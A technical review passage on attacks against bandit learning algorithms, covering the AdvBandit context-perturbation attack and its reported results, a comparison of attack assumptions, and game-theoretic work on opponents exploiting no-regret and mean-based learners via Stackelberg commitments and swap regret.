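An attacker who can alter only contexts cannot use the general argument, because it doesn't control the rewards. Garcelon and colleagues' context attack predicts LinUCB's choices from its formula. AdvBandit, which Telikani and Gandomi published in March 2026, instead learns to predict the victim's choices. Its attacker sees those choices and the true contexts, but not the rewards or the victim's internal state. Each arm has its own context, and the attacker may change every number in it by up to 0.3.

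In the standard test, the attacker may interfere in 200 of 5,000 rounds:

1. It watches the first 400 rounds without interfering.
2. It trains a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the victim. The surrogate gives each arm an estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus, and training adjusts both so that the victim's observed choices become likely. The attacker repeats the training every 100 rounds on the latest 400.
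3. In each later round, it scores the context for the chance of success, the possible damage and the risk of detection. It attacks only if the score is among the highest so far, with a cut-off that depends on how many attacks remain.
4. It sets three weights, for effectiveness, for keeping the altered context statistically normal and for avoiding sudden changes between attacks. A bandit algorithm of its own learns which weights work.
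5. It follows the surrogate's gradient to find a change that makes the victim likely to choose the arm with the lowest estimated reward.

The target can change from round to round, so the attacker aims to cause regret rather than promote one product. The attack also relies on some assumptions about the algorithm, since the surrogate has the same structure as a UCB rule.

Telikani and Gandomi tested it on five contextual bandit algorithms, four of which use neural networks. In each round, the learner had to find the one badly rated restaurant or film, or the one fake news article, among ten options. On the restaurant data, attacks succeeded 78.8 percent of the time against NeuralUCB, 76.6 percent against Neural-LinUCB, and 66.0 percent against NeuralTS, which uses Thompson sampling. The rate was lower against Ding and colleagues' robust algorithm, at 58.2 percent, and lowest against R-NeuralUCB,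 which gives less weight to suspicious records, at 53.4 percent.

The size of the damage is less certain. For R-NeuralUCB on the restaurant data with 200 attacks, AdvBandit's total regret is 673 in one table and 393 in another. The best rival attack in the second table caused a regret of 231. AdvBandit therefore caused 2.9 times as much regret as that rival if the first figure is right and 1.7 times as much if the second is, compared with the 2.8 claimed in the paper's introduction.

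Both figures imply that much of the harm happened in rounds the attacker left alone. A wrong choice adds at most 1 to the learner's regret, so 200 attacked rounds can account for at most 200. When the attacker made random changes instead, the total regret was only 134, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the rest. The false contexts probably corrupted the data the learner trained on, as they did in Garcelon and colleagues' experiments. The theoretical guarantee is of little use for these runs because it is at most 200 minus a term of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, which is about 206 for 5,000 rounds, before constants.

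Telikani and Gandomi configured and ran all the competing attacks themselves. Some of these originally had more access than AdvBandit, such as Liu and Lai's attack, which swaps actions, and Garcelon and colleagues' attacks on rewards. But the comparison used different versions. The one named after Liu and Lai made a fixed change of 0.3 in every round, and the one named after Garcelon and colleagues estimated gradients from 20 queries per update. The comparison therefore doesn't show that watching a victim's choices is better than having white-box access.

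One test gave the attacker more information by replacing the surrogate's reward estimates with the true rewards. The attack then succeeded more often (47 percent instead of 42 percent in that table) but caused slightly less regret (628 instead of 673), a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 50. True rewards may not help much because the attacker has to predict the victim's current reward estimates, which may be wrong. A fairer test of white-box access would give the attacker the victim's own network, but the paper's comparison of AdvBandit's components doesn't include this.

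### What each attacker needs

All of these attackers observe the learner's choices. The observation-free attack on mean-based learners doesn't require this, but the attacker must know which algorithm the learner uses. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the attack built for UCB.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it may change | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (Liu and Shroff) | Noise level | Reward, by any amount | Stated for any learner with logarithmic regret, but doubtful if the learner reacts to drift | Stated as log T; higher against UCB by the calculation above |
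| Noise replacement (Garcelon and colleagues) | Noise level; that the target earns more than 0 from every visitor | Reward, replaced by noise around 0 | Any no-regret learner for linear contextual bandits | Slower than T; log² T for LinUCB |
| Estimated changes (Garcelon and colleagues) | Noise level and limits on the contexts | Reward, lowered by at most 1 | Expert-based learners, if one expert nearly always recommends the target | Slower than T |
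| False losses, easier target (Ma and Zhou) | That the target's loss stays clearly below 1 | Loss, between 0 and 1 | Any no-regret adversarial bandit algorithm | $T^\alpha$ |
| False losses, any target (Ma and Zhou) | Regret rate α | Loss, between 0 and 1 | Any no-regret adversarial bandit algorithm | $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ |
| AdvBandit (Telikani and Gandomi) | True contexts; a UCB-like rule is assumed | Context, by up to 0.3 per number | Lower bound on the victim's regret, uninformative at the tested size | 200 of 5,000 rounds |
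| Attack built for UCB (Jun and colleagues, Zuo) | UCB's rule, settings and state | Reward, by any amount | UCB only | $\sqrt{\log T}$ |

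## Exploiting a known learner through ordinary play

An opponent in a repeated game can steer a learner without altering any data, because the learner learns from payoffs that depend on both players' moves. Companies already use learning algorithms to bid in advertising auctions and to set prices. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) points out that the other party is often a planner who knows how the learner behaves. Such an opponent wants to earn as much as possible and has no target arm.

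Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a game in which the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In place of 0.1, the paper uses a number that shrinks as the game gets longer. The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best reply to Bottom is Mid.

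### What a commitment is worth

The Stackelberg value of a game is the most a player can earn per round by committing first to a strategy, which may be random, against someone who then gives the best reply. Ties count in favour of the player who commits. If the opponent commits to playing Top with probability p, the results are:

| Probability of Top | Learner's best reply | Opponent's average payoff |
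|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mid | −2 |
| 0.5 to 0.91 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is at most 0 |
| Above 0.91 | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can earn nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, and the learner's regret guarantee limits how often it can give a worse reply. If two replies are equally good for the learner, the opponent changes its strategy slightly to break the tie. For example, playing Top 51 percent of the time makes Right the learner's only best reply and lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.04 per round.

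### A learner that reacts too late

Some no-regret learners let the opponent earn much more. Deng and colleagues consider mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose past total is clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_i$ be the total that action i would have earned so far. A learner is γ-mean-based if it plays action i with probability at most γ whenever

$$\sigma_i < \sigma_j - \gamma T$$

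for some other action j, and mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge and common versions of Exp3 qualify. The term had a different meaning in the observation-free attack described earlier.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

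| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action | Opponent's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | | 900 |

From round 501, Mid is the best reply. But Mid lost 500 during the first half and gains only 1 per round in the second, so its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the game ends. Before then, the learner plays Right for 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each. Deng and colleagues replace 0.1 with a shrinking number, and the opponent then earns T − o(T) in total, or about 1 per round on average.

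Hedge reacts more gradually, but the opponent earns almost as much against it. Over a million rounds with the usual learning rate, the opponent earns about 888,000, compared with 900,000 against the learner that always plays the action with the highest total.

The opponent needs to know both players' payoffs, the length of the game and that the learner is mean-based. The same plan works against every mean-based learner, without knowing the learner's settings, internal state or random draws and without observing its choices.

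### Why low swap regret protects the learner

The learner in the table has no regret in the ordinary sense, because no single action would have earned more than its total of 0. It earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 before it switched, and then earned nothing.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, with a separate replacement allowed for each action:

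$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u(a_t,b_t)\bigr].$$

Here $a_t$ is the opponent's move, $b_t$ is the learner's action, u is the learner's payoff, and π is a rule that maps each action to a replacement. The learner played Right only when the opponent played Bottom. Playing Mid in those 450 rounds would have earned 450, so the swap regret is 450.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, the opponent earns at most VT + o(T), where V is the Stackelberg value. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the frequencies of the opponent's moves within each group form a mixed strategy. Low swap regret means that the learner's action is close to a best reply to that strategy, so the opponent earns about what it would have earned by committing to it, which is at most V per round.

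The printed proof has a gap because it divides by the smallest amount by which any action falls short of a best reply, and this amount can shrink as T grows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a proof that avoids this problem. If the learner's average swap regret is r, the opponent earns at most V + Cr per round, where the constant C depends on the game.

C can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, but the opponent earns 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner replies Left. Replying Right would earn the learner only ε more. If ε = 0.001 and they played Up and Left for a million rounds, the opponent would earn a million, while the learner's swap regret would be only 1,000.

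A designer can build a learner with low swap regret from ordinary no-regret learners, using a method that Hartline attributes to Blum and Mansour. The combined learner runs one copy of an ordinary learner for each action. It sets its probabilities so that it plays each action exactly as often as it consults that action's copy, and it multiplies the payoffs given to each copy by the probability of consulting that copy. In the worked game, the copy for Right has almost no payoff history when the learner switches to Right. Mid then earns 1 in each round, so this copy soon recommends Mid, and the opponent loses 2 per round instead of earning 2. With k actions, the simplest version has a swap regret bound k times the ordinary regret bound.

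A learner that reacts quickly can still be exploited. Fikioris and colleagues give the example of online gradient ascent, which has low regret over every stretch of the game. In a game with three actions per player, an opponent who switches moves whenever the learner has settled on one action earns about T/2 over T rounds, compared with the Stackelberg value of T/3.

In some games, ordinary low regret is enough. A learner with only two actions has three swap rules, which are to always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so low regret implies low swap regret. This is why the worked game needs a third column. Zero-sum games are also safe, because anything the opponent earns above the Stackelberg value comes out of the learner's payoff and counts towards its regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how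 an opponent can still collect a share of the regret the learner is allowed by exploiting its particular update rule. That share depends on the game but does not shrink as the game gets longer. Against a well-tuned learner, the gain is on the order of √T over the whole game.

### Finding the best plan

Playing Top and then Bottom beats the Stackelberg value, but it is not obvious how to find the best plan in an arbitrary game. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a point in space that each of the opponent's moves pushes in a known direction. The space divides into regions according to which total is highest, and the region determines what the learner plays. The opponent must choose the most profitable path through these regions, the kind of planning problem that attackers solved earlier for gradient descent.

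*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed amount per round of the opponent's best one, even when the opponent knows all the payoffs and the learner's rule. The proof builds games from graphs, in which the opponent prepares a vertex and then collects a reward for it. If the opponent prepares two connected vertices, the learner's other actions limit the reward. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of vertices with no two connected, and finding such a set is known to be hard.

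The result concerns the worst case in games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it does not imply that a game with three columns is hard. In zero-sum games, the opponent can come within the learner's regret bound of the best plan by playing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find a good commitment by experiment, repeating one strategy until the learner settles on a reply and then trying another. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study how long this takes. They assume that every reply the learner might give is best against a reasonably large share of the opponent's strategies, since otherwise the opponent might never come across it.

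If the learner has low regret over every stretch of the game, the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the size of the game. For no-regret learners in general, Brown and colleagues guarantee only that an exponential number is enough. They also construct games in which the opponent has M moves. In these games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough against any learner with low swap regret, but one mean-based learner requires a number exponential in M.

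The difference comes from the mean-based learner's long memory, which makes it exploitable in a known game but also makes its payoffs slow to discover. In these games, the learner has safe actions that do fairly well against a mixture of the opponent's moves. It plays its best reply to a move only when that move dominates its whole history, so each test must be longer than the last by a constant factor. If each test had to double the history's length, testing 20 moves would take about a million rounds.

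A copy of the learner can shorten the search. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) give the opponent a simulator that predicts the learner's next probabilities from the history. If the simulator is accurate enough, the opponent needs only a polynomial number of interactions with the learner and simulator combined in a large class of games. The simulator contains more information than the learner's code, because its predictions also reflect the learner's payoffs.

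### Does exploitation harm the learner?

The opponent's gain in the worked game might suggest that mean-based learners have high regret. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, show that this does not follow. They add up the learner's payoffs in Deng and colleagues' game and find a total of at least

$$-\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt\gamma + 2\gamma\right)T,$$

whereas the best fixed action earns 0. Since γ shrinks as T grows, the regret is sublinear. In the million-round example with Hedge, it is only about 270. Durmann and Kleber conclude that mean-based learners are "predictable" rather than necessarily "exploitable", and that predictability may even help them, much as a commitment can help the player who moves first.

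Hartline nevertheless calls these learners manipulable, meaning that in some game, some opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by an average amount that does not vanish. Fikioris and colleagues likewise define non-manipulability by a limit on the opponent's earnings. Neither definition includes the learner's payoff, so a learner can be manipulable and still have low regret. The theorems are compatible, and the disagreement is about whether to use "manipulable", which suggests harm, for a learner that may not have lost anything.

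*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) uses "manipulation" in another sense. The learner moves first and tries to estimate something that only the other player knows, and manipulation means that the other player distorts its moves to mislead the learner. In one example, the distortion partly corrects a bias in the learner's method and reduces the learner's regret. The paper concludes that manipulation is not inherently harmful, although a learner could hardly count on its opponent to correct its biases.

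A learner with low regret can still be harmed, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, and an opponent who knows the algorithm would have played differently against a different one. In the 1,000-round game, an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret could average at most about 0 per round, which it can get by playing Top throughout. The learner would then earn close to 100 instead of 0. By this comparison, exploitation raises the opponent's total payoff by 900 and lowers the learner's by about 100. As the payoff of 0.1 shrinks to zero, the learner's loss disappears but the opponent's gain does not. Policy regret also misses this loss, because the opponent's plan depends on the learner's algorithm and not on the learner's moves.

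Auctions are a clearer case of harm. A seller can attract a mean-based buyer with low prices and then raise them, and the buyer keeps bidding high because high bids did well in the past. Hartline reports a result by Braverman and colleagues that the seller can take the buyer's entire surplus this way. If the buyer's value for each item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns the seller 0.25 per item on average and leaves the buyer 0.125. Under manipulation, the seller's average revenue approaches 0.5 and the buyer keeps almost nothing. Durmann and Kleber note that the buyer has no ordinary regret here either, so their calculation for the worked game cannot show that exploitation is harmless. They also cite studies of price competition and contracts in which both sides may gain.

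A stronger guarantee does not always earn the learner more. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing a learner with low swap regret never does worse, and may do better, by using an algorithm that guarantees only low ordinary regret. They also prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed moves that neither player wants to change), if both players have low swap regret, at least one would earn more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy.

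A mean-based learner can still have high regret. Durmann and Kleber give an example in which one action's rewards are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, a learner that always picks the action with the higher total so far picks the one whose next reward is 0. After 1,000 rounds its total reward is at most ½, whereas either action alone would have given about 500. They also prove that a version of Exp3 is both mean-based and no-regret, but with the settings in their theorem, the regret bound grows like $T^{11/12}$, which is about 316,000 for a million rounds, before constants.

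Budgets can separate the two properties in the opposite direction. Fikioris and colleagues study players with a spending limit for the whole game, such as advertisers in auctions. Under such a limit, no learner can guarantee low regret against every opponent, because it has no way to determine whether to spend now or save for later. The opponent's benchmark also changes, because the opponent may earn more by committing to two phases with different spending than by committing to a single strategy.

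Fikioris and colleagues construct a learner that no opponent can manipulate beyond this benchmark but whose regret is linear even against an opponent that draws its moves from a fixed distribution. The learner's forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but both kinds lead it to the same cautious action. The errors cancel, and the learner never finds a better action that it could afford on average. Their main algorithm therefore tracks two kinds of forecasting error, one to limit what the opponent can earn and the other to keep the learner's regret low.
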